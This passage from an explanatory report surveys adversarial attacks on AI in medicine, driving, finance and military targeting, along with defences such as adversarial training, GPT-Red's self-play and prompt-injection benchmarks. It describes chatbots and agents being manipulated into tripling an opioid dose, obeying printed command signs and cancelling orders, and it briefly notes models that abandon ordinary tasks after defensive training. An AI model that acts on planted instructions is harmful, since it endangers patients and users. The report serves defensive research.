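Some medical AI already acts with little supervision. In December 2025, Utah began piloting a system from the company Doctronic that renews certain prescriptions without a doctor's direct sign-off. Physicians review the first 250 cases, according to Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot*. According to Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026), the security firm Mindgard gave Doctronic's public chatbot fake regulatory updates, and the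 chatbot then tripled the standard dose of the opioid OxyContin.

Mindgard did not test the version that Utah uses. Doctronic replied that its programmes exclude controlled substances such as OxyContin, regardless of what appears in a conversation. If so, a fixed rule would have stopped this error from becoming a prescription. For drugs the programmes allow, safety would depend on the company's other checks.

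All of these results come from tests and demonstrations. None of them documents an attack on a real patient's care.

### Driving

People attack driverless cars on real streets, usually by simple means. In Denver, a man has repeatedly stopped Waymo cars by pulling in front of them, then trapped them with traffic cones and thrown eggs at them. *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) reports seven such incidents in October 2026, which together cost Waymo about $2,000. The man's motive is unknown, but his car is registered to a company that supplies cars to drivers for Lyft, a Waymo competitor.

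The cars interpreted the cones correctly. They treat cones as marking areas they must not enter, which is usually right, and the man used that caution to immobilise them. A car that ignored cones would be harder to trap but more dangerous to road workers.

An attacker who wants to crash a car would have to make it misread the road. Most attackers cannot access the car's software, but anyone can put a sticker on a sign. In 2019, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* reported the first successful attack of this kind on a commercial car's sign recognition. Later papers reported high success rates, mostly against models that researchers had built or downloaded.

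Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, a paper for the NDSS 2025 security conference, tested whether such attacks work on cars sold to the public. They borrowed or rented four car models from leading brands, all from 2023 or 2024, and reproduced three published attacks that use stickers to hide a sign from a car's camera. They designed each attack using two publicly available AI models, then tried it on stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs.

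Not every car recognised both signs, so there were 30 combinations of car, sign and attack. The researchers tried each one three times. Only two combinations worked, both against the same car's stop-sign detection, but they worked every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, whereas the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for attacks transferred to unfamiliar models.

One likely reason is that many cars keep detected signs in memory. Wang and colleagues showed each of four cars a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the cars still responded as if the sign were there. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign.

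Suppose a car has ten chances to detect a stop sign, and stickers hide the sign with 90% probability each time, independently. An ordinary test would measure a 90% success rate for the attack. But the chance of hiding the sign all ten times is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. When Wang and colleagues took memory into account, some attacks with reported success rates of roughly 50 to 90% succeeded at most 6.6% of the time.

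Memory has the opposite effect on fake signs. If a car has a 10% chance of accepting a fake sign at each of ten moments, the chance that it accepts it at least once is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The researchers did not try fake signs on the four cars, so their low success rate applies only to hiding real signs.

Memory also cannot explain all the failed attacks. The only car the stickers fooled does remember signs, and the only car without this memory resisted every attack. Some of the attacks probably failed because they did not transfer from the public models to the cars' own software. An attacker who bought one of these cars and practised on it might do better.

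According to *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026), earlier research found that attacks that made an object detector miss objects more than 70% of the time could have no effect on a complete driving system. Such a system tracks objects over time and plans its route before it steers, so a brief mistake by the detector may not affect how the car drives.

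Some newer, experimental vehicles decide what to do using a vision-language model, which can interpret both images and text. This lets attackers use written commands seen by the camera, a form of prompt injection. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) put printed signs with misleading commands in front of such systems. The signs succeeded 81.8% of the time against DriveLM, a research driving system, and their success rate reached 87% or more against a real robotic vehicle. Success depended on a sign's appearance as well as its wording. In one example, the system correctly stopped for pedestrians despite a sign telling it to proceed, but drove on when the same sign had slightly different colours.

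Other researchers have attacked how vehicles steer and judge distance. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), the attacker's car drives ahead of the victim's car and displays patterns that influence how the victim's car steers, while both cars obey the traffic rules. In simulation, this led the victim's car to the attacker's chosen destination on 34 of 39 routes. A thief or kidnapper could use such an attack. Black-and-white stripes can also make a vehicle misjudge its distance from an obstacle, according to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026).

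These results are reasons to test commercial vehicles against the same attacks, but as the sticker experiments show, they are poor estimates of how often the attacks would succeed on the road.

### Finance

In finance, an attacker may need only the access that an ordinary customer has. Borrowers fill in their own loan applications, companies write their own accounts, and traders place orders that other firms' models analyse. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveys 17 types of attack on financial AI and notes that attackers often use legitimate channels like these.

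The attacker's changes have to be plausible. For example, a company's assets must equal its liabilities plus its equity. If the company overstates its assets by $1 million, it must also raise the other side of the balance sheet by $1 million, or a simple check will expose the fraud. Methods such as PGD can search only for changes that keep the accounts balanced. A trader who wants to mislead a competitor's model is limited by money instead, because placing orders ties up funds and risks losing them.

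Zeng and colleagues cite experiments in which attacks that respected such limits still caused wrong decisions without immediately triggering alarms. They also warn that automation can make a small error persist. Suppose a credit model approves several fraudulent borrowers, who make their first few payments on time. The lender may then retrain the model on data that labels them as good customers, making it more likely to approve similar fraudsters.

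This evidence is weaker than the evidence from road tests. Banks rarely share their data or systems, so outsiders struggle to reproduce results, and researchers have tested many defences only on simplified problems. The fraud against a Chinese tax office described earlier is a documented case with a large loss, but the criminals defeated an identity check rather than a credit or trading model.

### Military advice

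An enemy has reason to mislead software that helps choose targets. Armies used camouflage and dummy tanks long before computer vision. Against a system like Maven, an enemy can change how its vehicles and buildings look and plant false messages for the other side to intercept. The enemy would normally have no copy of the software to test these methods on.

Published experiments show that some related systems are vulnerable. Burbano and colleagues also attacked CloudTrack, a research system that helps a drone find an object from a description. Printed signs misled it up to 95.5% of the time. In simulation, their attacks succeeded 72.8% of the time against a system that chooses where a drone should make an emergency landing.

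Neither system is a military product, and the attackers could test signs on the underlying model in advance. Burbano and colleagues also note that their attack does not work on simpler vision networks, which cannot follow written commands. A military detector that only marks vehicles in a video might therefore ignore such a sign, though other changes to the scene could still fool it.

Prompt injection against Claude, the language model in Maven, is conjecture. An enemy would have to get text to Claude through Maven, Claude would have to follow the instructions in it, and its output would have to change a strike. The lack of public reports is only weak evidence that this hasn't happened, because armed forces have good reason to keep such failures secret.

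### Why people over-rely on AI

In medicine and military targeting, a person usually makes the final decision and may catch the AI's error. For this reason, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, call an attack that fools only the AI "only halfway successful". They searched a list of 9,275 papers on adversarial examples and found only nine that dealt seriously with human factors, though they may have missed some because they narrowed the list using keywords and an automatic measure of similarity.

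A human check works less well if people rely too much on the machine, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. They may follow a wrong recommendation, as analysts did in Microsoft's phishing trial, or miss a problem because the machine did not flag it.

People can over-rely on AI without being careless. Checking every output thoroughly would remove most of the benefit of using AI, and it makes sense to check a system less after a long run of correct answers. But an attacker can wait until users are checking less. In simulations, Fan and colleagues found that more frequent attacks were not always more effective, because users who notice errors stop relying on the system. A few well-timed attacks can have more influence than frequent ones.

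Time pressure makes checking harder. A doctor reviewing a routine prescription may have time to look up the dose, but one in an emergency department may not. On the first day of the 2026 war in Iran, American forces struck a target every 86 seconds or less on average. Many people presumably shared the work, so each decision could have taken longer than that. Still, the pace suggests that human checks may add little if the number of people checking does not grow with the number of decisions.

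Expertise may not be enough either. Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026), in *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, asked 225 physicians from 42 countries to make decisions about anonymised cases in neurocritical care, a field in which they all had expertise. Each physician unknowingly used the same model under two sets of instructions, one to steer them towards the correct options and the other to steer them towards harmful ones.

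| | Helpful instructions | Harmful instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful decisions | 2% | 49% |
| Correct decisions | 83% | 25% |
| Physicians who made at least one harmful decision | 21 | 190 |

More experienced physicians were not clearly better protected. Of the 190 physicians who made harmful decisions under the harmful instructions, 141 reported nothing unusual about the AI. Only two physicians suspected that it was systematically steering or manipulating them.

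This attacker was much more powerful than one who adds a note to a patient's record, because the harmful instructions shaped everything the model said in the conversation. A hospital could face this threat if someone tampered with its AI system or the supplier were dishonest. The physicians were also working on anonymised cases and could not examine the patients.

### The study of manipulated explanations

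Many AI systems explain their recommendations, partly so that people can judge whether to accept them. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) tested whether an attacker could use explanations to keep people's trust in wrong answers. In their study, the AI has already made a mistake, and the attacker controls only how the AI justifies it.

The study had 205 participants, recruited from an American university and an online work platform. They saw 40 exam-style questions in random order, each with the AI's answer and a short explanation. The answer was right for 10 questions and wrong for 30. A language model wrote the explanations, varying the type of reasoning, evidence, tone and presentation over the same range for right and wrong answers. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and gave the main reason for their rating.

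In about 65% of cases, participants said they had relied on the explanation. Their average trust in those cases was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Participants relied on their own knowledge in about a fifth of cases with wrong answers and a quarter of those with right ones. Their average trust was then 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones.

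The nearly equal scores of 4.53 and 4.59 probably exaggerate the effect. Participants gave their reason after seeing the answer, and someone who recognised a mistake would be likely to credit their own knowledge. People may therefore have relied on the explanation mostly when they had not noticed a problem. Across all cases, trust was about 0.37 points lower for wrong answers, which is still a small difference on a seven-point scale.

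The effect depended heavily on the question. On easy questions, average trust was 3.69 for wrong answers and 4.98 for right ones. On hard questions, people trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones, by 0.20 points. The subject also mattered:

| Subject | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 |
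| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 |
| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 |

A reader can often find a mistake in a mathematical argument by following the steps, but a false claim about a drug is harder to detect without medical knowledge or another source. The most persuasive explanations generally cited studies or statistics in a neutral tone, as an expert might. Flattery and emotional language were usually less effective.

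Participants with less formal education and the youngest adults differed less in how much they trusted right and wrong answers. People aged 18 to 24 trusted wrong answers only 0.14 points less than right ones, compared with 1.07 points less among those aged 65 and over, though the oldest group was small.

The study measured the trust people reported, not whether they acted on the advice. The participants were not professionals making decisions in their own field, and nothing serious depended on their answers. The study also doesn't show how much the explanations added, because no one was shown wrong answers without them. It does show that an explanation does little to protect readers from a wrong answer when they have no other way to check it.

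### When people catch the AI's errors

In other experiments, people corrected bad advice. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave 228 American critical-care physicians six difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers chose cases in which an AI system often gave poor advice. Physicians who saw its simple recommendations chose the best treatment in 56.3% of decisions. If they had always followed the AI, they would have done so in only 31.8%.

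The researchers also tested less prescriptive advice, which left more of the reasoning to the physician. Physicians who received this advice did worse, choosing the best treatment in 42.9% of decisions. Sivaraman and colleagues think a clear but weak recommendation may have prompted physicians to reconsider their own assessment.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in ordinary clinical practice, also found little sign of over-reliance. Some physicians received a chatbot's assessment before seeing a patient. The researchers could not reliably distinguish these physicians' notes from those written without the chatbot, whether in diagnosis, test ordering or treatment. If the physicians had simply copied the chatbot's assessments, the notes should have differed.

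Neither study involved an attack on the AI. The sepsis system made accidental errors, whereas the model in Barrit and colleagues' experiment generated arguments for a harmful option during a conversation. The tasks also differed, so the difference in results cannot be attributed to those arguments alone. Still, physicians who catch accidental errors may miss ones that an attacker has designed to be convincing.

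Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which clinicians deferred more to an AI's suggestion if they saw it before forming their own judgment. If the suggestion is wrong, later evidence may not correct the mistake. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an AI system wrongly classified some patients as highly sensitive to a drug. Most physicians gave these patients more doses, and then judged the drug to be more effective for them.

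Sakib and colleagues found that language models also do better when they check a claim separately. The researchers took cases in which a system had accepted a false passage and asked the same underlying model to compare that passage with the patient's symptoms and test results. The model rejected the passage in 84 to 89% of cases. It had enough medical knowledge to recognise the problem but had not used it when the passage was part of the record.

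A human check is therefore most useful when the person has time, relevant knowledge and evidence that the attacker could not alter. If someone plants a false note in a patient's record, a doctor who reads the same record may make the same mistake as the AI, but a new blood test could reveal the error. If Maven marks a decoy as a target, an officer who reviews the same video may also be fooled, but a different sensor or a report from someone nearby might expose the decoy.

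## How robust can training make a model?

Human checks often fail when the checker sees only what the attacker has altered, so developers also try to make the model harder to fool. The most widely studied method is adversarial training, which trains the model on examples of attacks.

### An inner search and an outer adjustment

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights to lower its standard risk, the average loss on normal inputs. Adversarial training lowers robust risk instead. With θ for the weights, the aim is:

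min over θ of E[max over allowed changes d of loss(f_θ(x + d), y)]

The max is an inner search, usually done with PGD, for the allowed change to each training image that most harms the current model's performance. The min is an outer step that adjusts the weights so that the model does better on the altered images. Training then repeats the search, because the old attacks may no longer be the worst for the adjusted model.

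For the linear classifier described earlier, the inner search is a single sum. Shifting every feature by up to ε changes the score by at most ε times the total size of the weights. With 1,000 weights of size 0.01, the total is 10, so shifts of 0.03 can lower the score by 0.3. A classifier with ten weights of size 0.1 would have a total of 1, so the same shifts could lower its score by only 0.03. Adversarial training therefore favours a few strong features over many weak ones. If the weak features also helped the classifier with ordinary inputs, it will get more of those inputs wrong after adversarial training.

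The inner search also greatly increases the computation needed for training. Each step of PGD takes about as much computation as a step of ordinary training, so running ten steps per image requires about 11 times as much in total. Adversarially trained models also benefit a lot from extra training images, which increase the computation further.

Training corrects only the mistakes that the inner search finds. If the threat model allows changes of eight brightness levels per pixel, the formula doesn't reward the model for withstanding changes of 16 levels, or a sticker. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) further trained an image classifier on photographs, half of them overlaid with a semi-transparent geometric pattern. The classifier became more robust to patterns of other shapes, but not to patterns in new colours. Six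 people shown similar images named the object correctly more than 93% of the time, however heavy the pattern.

### The accuracy cost in image models

Papers on robust image classifiers usually report accuracy with and without an attack, but rarely include an ordinary model's accuracy for comparison. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) added that comparison for 186 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of adversarially trained classifiers. RobustBench tests each model with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks.

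The most robust model on CIFAR-10 correctly classifies 93.6% of normal images and 75.28% of attacked ones when the attacker can change each pixel by up to eight levels out of 255. The best ordinary model correctly classifies 99.5% of normal images. On ImageNet, a much harder test with 1,000 classes, the most robust model classifies 78.8% of normal images and 62.12% of attacked ones correctly, with attacks limited to four levels per pixel. The best ordinary model classifies 91.0% of normal images correctly.

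The robust model's 75.28% accuracy under attack is a great improvement on the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier that Crawford and colleagues attacked, which fell to 0.7% with the same budget of eight levels. But the robust model is right on only 93.6% of normal images, so it makes about 13 times as many mistakes on them as a model that is right on 99.5%. An attacker can also still fool it on about a fifth of the images it would otherwise classify correctly.

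How much accuracy the robust models lose on normal images depends on which ordinary model they are compared with. The table shows how many percentage points their average accuracy on these images falls below each of four reference points.

| Test | Robust models | Best ordinary model | Median ordinary model | Same or similar architecture | Same architecture only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, limit on each pixel | 98 | 12.0 | 11.4 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
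| CIFAR-10, limit on total change | 20 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 38 | 29.5 | 24.3 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet | 30 | 17.9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

On ImageNet, the robust model scores 17.9 points lower than the best ordinary model, but only 8.5 points lower than an ordinary model with the same architecture. Much of the larger gap arises because the best ordinary models use newer or bigger designs that nobody on the leaderboard has made robust. The 8.5-point gap is therefore the better measure of what adversarial training does to a network. For a hospital choosing between products, the relevant gap is 17.9 points, or something close to it, because the hospital could buy the best ordinary model instead.

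The matched figures are less certain than they look. For about half the robust models, Bunzel could find no published accuracy for an ordinary network of the same design and used a similar network's instead. The last column excludes those models, which leaves only ten for CIFAR-100. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 models were also trained on extra data, which may make their loss of accuracy look too small. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024.

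### Is the trade-off unavoidable?

Bunzel cites a 2019 theoretical argument by Tsipras and colleagues that the trade-off is inherent. A simplified example shows how it could be. Suppose a classifier must tell two classes apart using one strong feature and 10,000 weak ones. The strong feature is +1 or −1 and points to the right class 90% of the time. Each weak feature is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, plus a shift of 0.03 towards the right class.

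Added together, the weak features point to the right class about 99.9% of the time, because their shifts total 300 while the noise in the total has a standard deviation of only 100. But an attacker who can move each feature by 0.06 can turn every shift of +0.03 into −0.03, and the sum is then wrong 99.9% of the time. The same attacker can hardly affect the strong feature.

| What the classifier relies on | Accuracy without an attack | Accuracy under attack |
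|---|---|---|
| The 10,000 weak features | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| The strong feature | 90% | 90% |

Better training would not make the first classifier robust. After the attack, the weak features of one class look exactly like the normal weak features of the other, so they no longer contain any information about the class. This fits Ilyas and colleagues' experiment with mislabelled pictures.

Photographs differ from this example because they still contain enough information for the right answer after an attacker changes them. People can recognise the dog in both versions. A model that used the same information as people could therefore be robust without losing accuracy, but nobody has yet trained such a model.

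Encouragingly, the accuracy gap between robust and ordinary models has narrowed. Robust ImageNet models published in 2019 averaged 62.6% on normal images, 25 points below the best ordinary model of the time. Those from 2024 averaged 77.4%, less than 14 points below the best ordinary model at that time. In Bunzel's matched comparisons, one robust ImageNet model beat the ordinary version of its architecture by 0.39 points. Other researchers have argued that a better definition of robustness would remove much of the conflict between robustness and accuracy.

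Part of the remaining gap under attack may come from the tests. Zimmerli and colleagues cite earlier research in which robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 levelled off near 90%, partly because some of the attacked images also fooled humans. If a change of eight levels can make a small, blurry frog look like a bird to people, a model's answer of "bird" is weak evidence of a flaw in the model.

The trade-off therefore looks unavoidable for some kinds of data, but it is unclear whether this is true for photographs. Either way, someone choosing an image model today still faces the trade-off.

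### GPT-Red

The formula fits attacks on language models less well. Someone who plants an instruction in a web page can write anything, so the inner search is not limited to small changes, and a word cannot be changed by a tiny amount as a pixel can. Developers often use a second language model for this search. They train it by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many outputs and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a reward.

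The largest published example is OpenAI's GPT-Red, which Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe in *GPT-Red*. OpenAI spent about as much computation on it as on the reinforcement learning of its recent commercial models. GPT-Red learned by self-play, which means that attacker and defenders trained against each other. A round of training goes roughly as follows:

1. The training program picks a task, a defender model to do it, and a goal for the attacker, such as making the defender send private data to an outside address.
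2. GPT-Red may alter one thing that the defender will read, such as a search result or an email. It can try out drafts on the defender and see how it responds.
3. GPT-Red submits its final version, and automatic checks reject it if it breaks the rules.
4. The defender does the task. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works, and the defender earns one if it resists the attack and finishes its task.
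5. The program updates both models.

As the defenders learned to resist one kind of attack, GPT-Red succeeded less often until it found another. In early trials with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training against many defenders pushed it to look for the particular weaknesses of each.

One attack it found was text that imitates the defender's private reasoning. The defender mistakes the attacker's instruction for its own conclusion and acts on it. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), a summary of the work, reports that the success rate of these attacks reached 95% or more against GPT-5.1, a 2025 model.

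To compare GPT-Red with people, Wallace and colleagues used scenarios from a public prompt injection competition run by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026). GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, and the human attackers succeeded in 13%. The chance to practise on the target seems to explain part of the difference. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as the humans when it had no access to the target, and much better when it did. Wallace and colleagues note that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red has never tried.

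GPT-Red also attacked a real system, an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancel another customer's order.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. Sol, one of the model's three versions, fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, in which the user's message tries to override the developer's instructions. Attacks that imitate the model's reasoning now work less than 10% of the time. When Wallace and colleagues reran the human attacks from the competition, none succeeded.

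Harder tests gave less impressive results. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. They also kept whole categories of task, including software development, out of training. Across these tests, the model resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks. Because the attacks were unusually strong, this range is a poor measure of everyday risk, but it shows that resistance to familiar attacks only partly carries over to stronger or less familiar ones.

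GPT-Red has had less training on attacks that use images, attacks spread over several messages, and jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden help from the model. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes it as weak at attacks over several messages. GPT-5.6 will therefore have learned less from GPT-Red about resisting these three kinds of attack than about resisting single pieces of planted text.

OpenAI reports that the extra training did not affect GPT-5.6's ordinary abilities or make it refuse more legitimate requests. If so, robustness training may reduce ordinary performance much less in language models than in image models. One possible reason is that an image model has to stop using patterns that help it classify normal images, whereas a language model has to ignore instructions planted by strangers, which seldom help with its user's task.

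### Prompt injection rates in 2026

Anthropic tested its own and other developers' models on a benchmark of indirect prompt injections. According to TechFeed, the benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, and Anthropic built it with the security company Gray Swan and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes these results:

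| Model | Success in one attempt | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Not given | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Not given | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Not given | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | Not given | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Not given | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Not given | 43.9% |

A single attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded more often than 15 attempts on Opus 5. Even so, Opus 5's 2.0% attack success rate within 15 attempts is high for an agent that reads thousands of emails a day, since anyone can send it one.

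Successful attacks on Sol seem to cluster in certain scenarios. If each attempt had an independent 3.1% chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed 38% of the time, but the actual rate was 20.0%. Sol probably resists repeated attacks in some scenarios and fails easily in others. An attacker who can choose the target would look for the scenarios where it fails easily.

The most puzzling result is that Sol did barely better than GPT-5.5, even though OpenAI had trained Sol on GPT-Red's attacks. On Anthropic's benchmark, Luna was by far the weakest of the three versions of GPT-5.6, but OpenAI's own tests ranked them in the opposite order. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna.

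Anthropic and OpenAI used different attacks and scenarios, and perhaps different model settings. But either company should expect a model trained on one family of attacks to do best on tests that resemble that family. Both companies were also testing their own products, which is a reason to want outside tests.

An agent's robustness depends as much on the kind of work it does as on the model. According to VentureBeat, attackers who targeted Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed in all 200 attempts. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. Additional safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1%. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5's browser agent in 129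 test scenarios.

Attack success rates have fallen quickly. On an older Gray Swan benchmark, strong attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. These figures are not directly comparable with those for Opus 5. Anthropic retired an earlier benchmark because its models had nearly reached a perfect score.

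All the models in the table now have successors, so the rates describe the field as of summer 2026. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the system card (the safety report) for two later Anthropic models, notes further improvement against indirect prompt injection.

### When more attacks make a weaker defence

Developers who train on successful attacks usually assume that more attacks are better. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption in November 2026 with RL-Hammer and PISmith, two published programs that learn to write prompt injections. Each program attacked two small language models on 560 practice tasks, and the researchers kept every attack that worked.

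Against the model Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, compared with 33.39% and 4,282 for RL-Hammer. Against Llama-3.1-8B, PISmith did only slightly better.

The researchers then trained fresh copies of each model on one collection or the other. They used two methods, reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning (in which the model learns to copy correct actions). Finally, they tested the trained models with three unfamiliar attacks on 40 new tasks. The table shows the success rate of the most effective attack.

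| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's larger collection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% | 20.0% |

The larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four cases. But only the first difference is large, at 19 hijacked tasks against 11. The other three are differences of one or two tasks out of 40, where each task counts for 2.5 percentage points. Zorz (2026) points out in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the researchers chose these 40 tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them.

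The experiment compares two collections of attacks and shows that the number of attacks poorly predicts how much a model will learn from them. It does not show that adversarial training leaves a model worse off than no training.

He and colleagues think the larger collection was too repetitive. Once a program finds a trick that works, such as telling the agent that it has already finished the user's task, it can earn rewards by using the trick everywhere. Both programs have features meant to encourage variety, but these measure differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers found that it could satisfy them by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

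To test the explanation, He and colleagues used a language model to describe how each attack worked, grouped the descriptions into techniques, and measured how well those techniques accounted for a separate set of attacks. This score stopped rising early in training for both programs. They then built PIPETTE, a system that gives the attacking program an extra reward when it succeeds with a technique that is not yet in the collection. PIPETTE's score kept rising and ended well above the others.

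Attackers who rewrote their text over about 250 attempts succeeded against models trained with PIPETTE in at most 10% of the 40 tasks. PIPETTE also changes how the defender learns, so variety may not be the only cause of this result.

The other training methods made the small models less useful. Qwen3-4B completed 61.9% of ordinary tasks before this training and between 49.5% and 60.8% after it. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 40.2% to between 15.5% and 29.9%. A model can avoid an attack by abandoning the task whenever a document looks suspicious, and simple forms of training do little to discourage that. Training does not always reduce usefulness, since Qwen3-4B completed 65.0% of the tasks with PIPETTE.

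A new attacker can still overcome a model that seems well defended. *PISmith* (2026) reports that its attack on Meta-SecAlign-8B, a model trained to resist prompt injection, succeeded in 87% of single attempts and in every case within ten attempts. In the Go experiments, new attackers also beat systems that seemed well defended.

### Size

If models became more robust as they grew, developers would gain robustness without special training. Zimmerli and colleagues tested 36 image models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. On average, the attack success rate was 13.4 percentage points lower for each tenfold increase in model size and 3.2 points lower for each tenfold increase in data. At those rates, matching the effect of a tenfold increase in model size would take more than 10,000 times as much data. But the larger models had usually also been trained on more data, so these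 simple trends do not separate the effect of size from that of data.

The quality of the data also mattered. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, was trained on carefully selected images. Two models trained on about 155 times as many images were almost as robust.

Most of these "attacks" were disturbances such as noise, weather effects, patterns, and drawings in place of photographs. Nobody searched for the most damaging change to each image, so the study is better evidence about robustness to accidents than to attackers.

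The evidence for language models is mixed. Zimmerli and colleagues cite research that found larger models were not consistently more robust, and that attackers gained more from extra computation than defenders did. It also found that defensive training was more effective on larger models, which might eventually favour the defender.

### Reasoning time

Developers can now let many language models reason for longer before they answer. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) starts from a finding by Zaremba and colleagues that longer reasoning made many text attacks much less likely to succeed. The benefit was much smaller for images. Altered pictures fooled OpenAI's o1-v 46% of the time at first, and 39% of the time when it reasoned for as long as the test allowed.

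McDonald and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps only if the model can already make some sense of the attacked input. They tested this on three versions of a model that answers questions about images, which had received no adversarial training, some, or a lot. They used PGD to alter an image so that the model would repeat an insult, and in half the tests they also instructed the model in the prompt to ignore any text in the image. The table shows the attacker's loss after 300 steps. A higher loss means the attack was further from working.

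| Adversarial training | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | Attack succeeded |
| Some | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| A lot | 12.4 | 21.1 |

The warning clearly helped only the most robust version. Each figure is an average of only two runs, but another experiment supports the same conclusion. Longer reasoning did little for a newer model until the researchers adversarially trained the part that processes images. In one example, both versions received an altered picture of a weevil, a beetle with a long snout. The robust version mentioned the snout 28 times in its reasoning and answered correctly. The original mentioned it four times, concluded that it was absent and answered incorrectly.

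For attacks on images, more reasoning time supplements adversarial training but does not replace it. Text attacks may be different, because the model can usually read the attacker's words correctly and only has to choose how to respond.

### General progress

Prompt injection rates have fallen from one Claude model to the next. Developers have been training their models against these attacks while also making them more capable, so the trend doesn't show whether robustness comes with general ability.

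Comparisons between models suggest that capability alone doesn't make a model robust. GPT-5.6 Sol is the most capable version of GPT-5.6, yet on Anthropic's benchmark, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts ten times as often against it as against Opus 5, and about as often as against its predecessor. In OpenAI's indirect tests, it was slightly easier to attack than the two less capable versions.

Wallace and colleagues provide more direct evidence that training improves robustness. In a controlled experiment, they trained copies of the same defender against three attackers: a fixed language model, a fixed model that could test its attacks first, and one that learned through self-play. The defender trained against the self-play attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust. General progress in AI may still help defenders indirectly, since OpenAI built GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, its best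 model at the time, but attackers can use better models too.

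## Can robustness be proved?

New attacks have often beaten models that withstood all earlier ones, so some researchers look for guarantees that hold whatever the attacker tries. A robustness certificate is a proof that no change to a particular input within a stated perturbation budget alters the model's output. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model gets right and that have such a proof.

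The linear classifier described earlier is easy to certify. Shifts of up to ε per feature move its score by at most 10ε, so an input that scores 0.2 stays above zero as long as ε is below 0.02, and nobody has to run an attack to check this. Neural networks are harder to certify because the same change can affect the output differently for different inputs. Researchers either calculate bounds on the network's outputs or have the network classify many copies of the input with random noise added and take the majority vote.

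### Bounding a network's outputs

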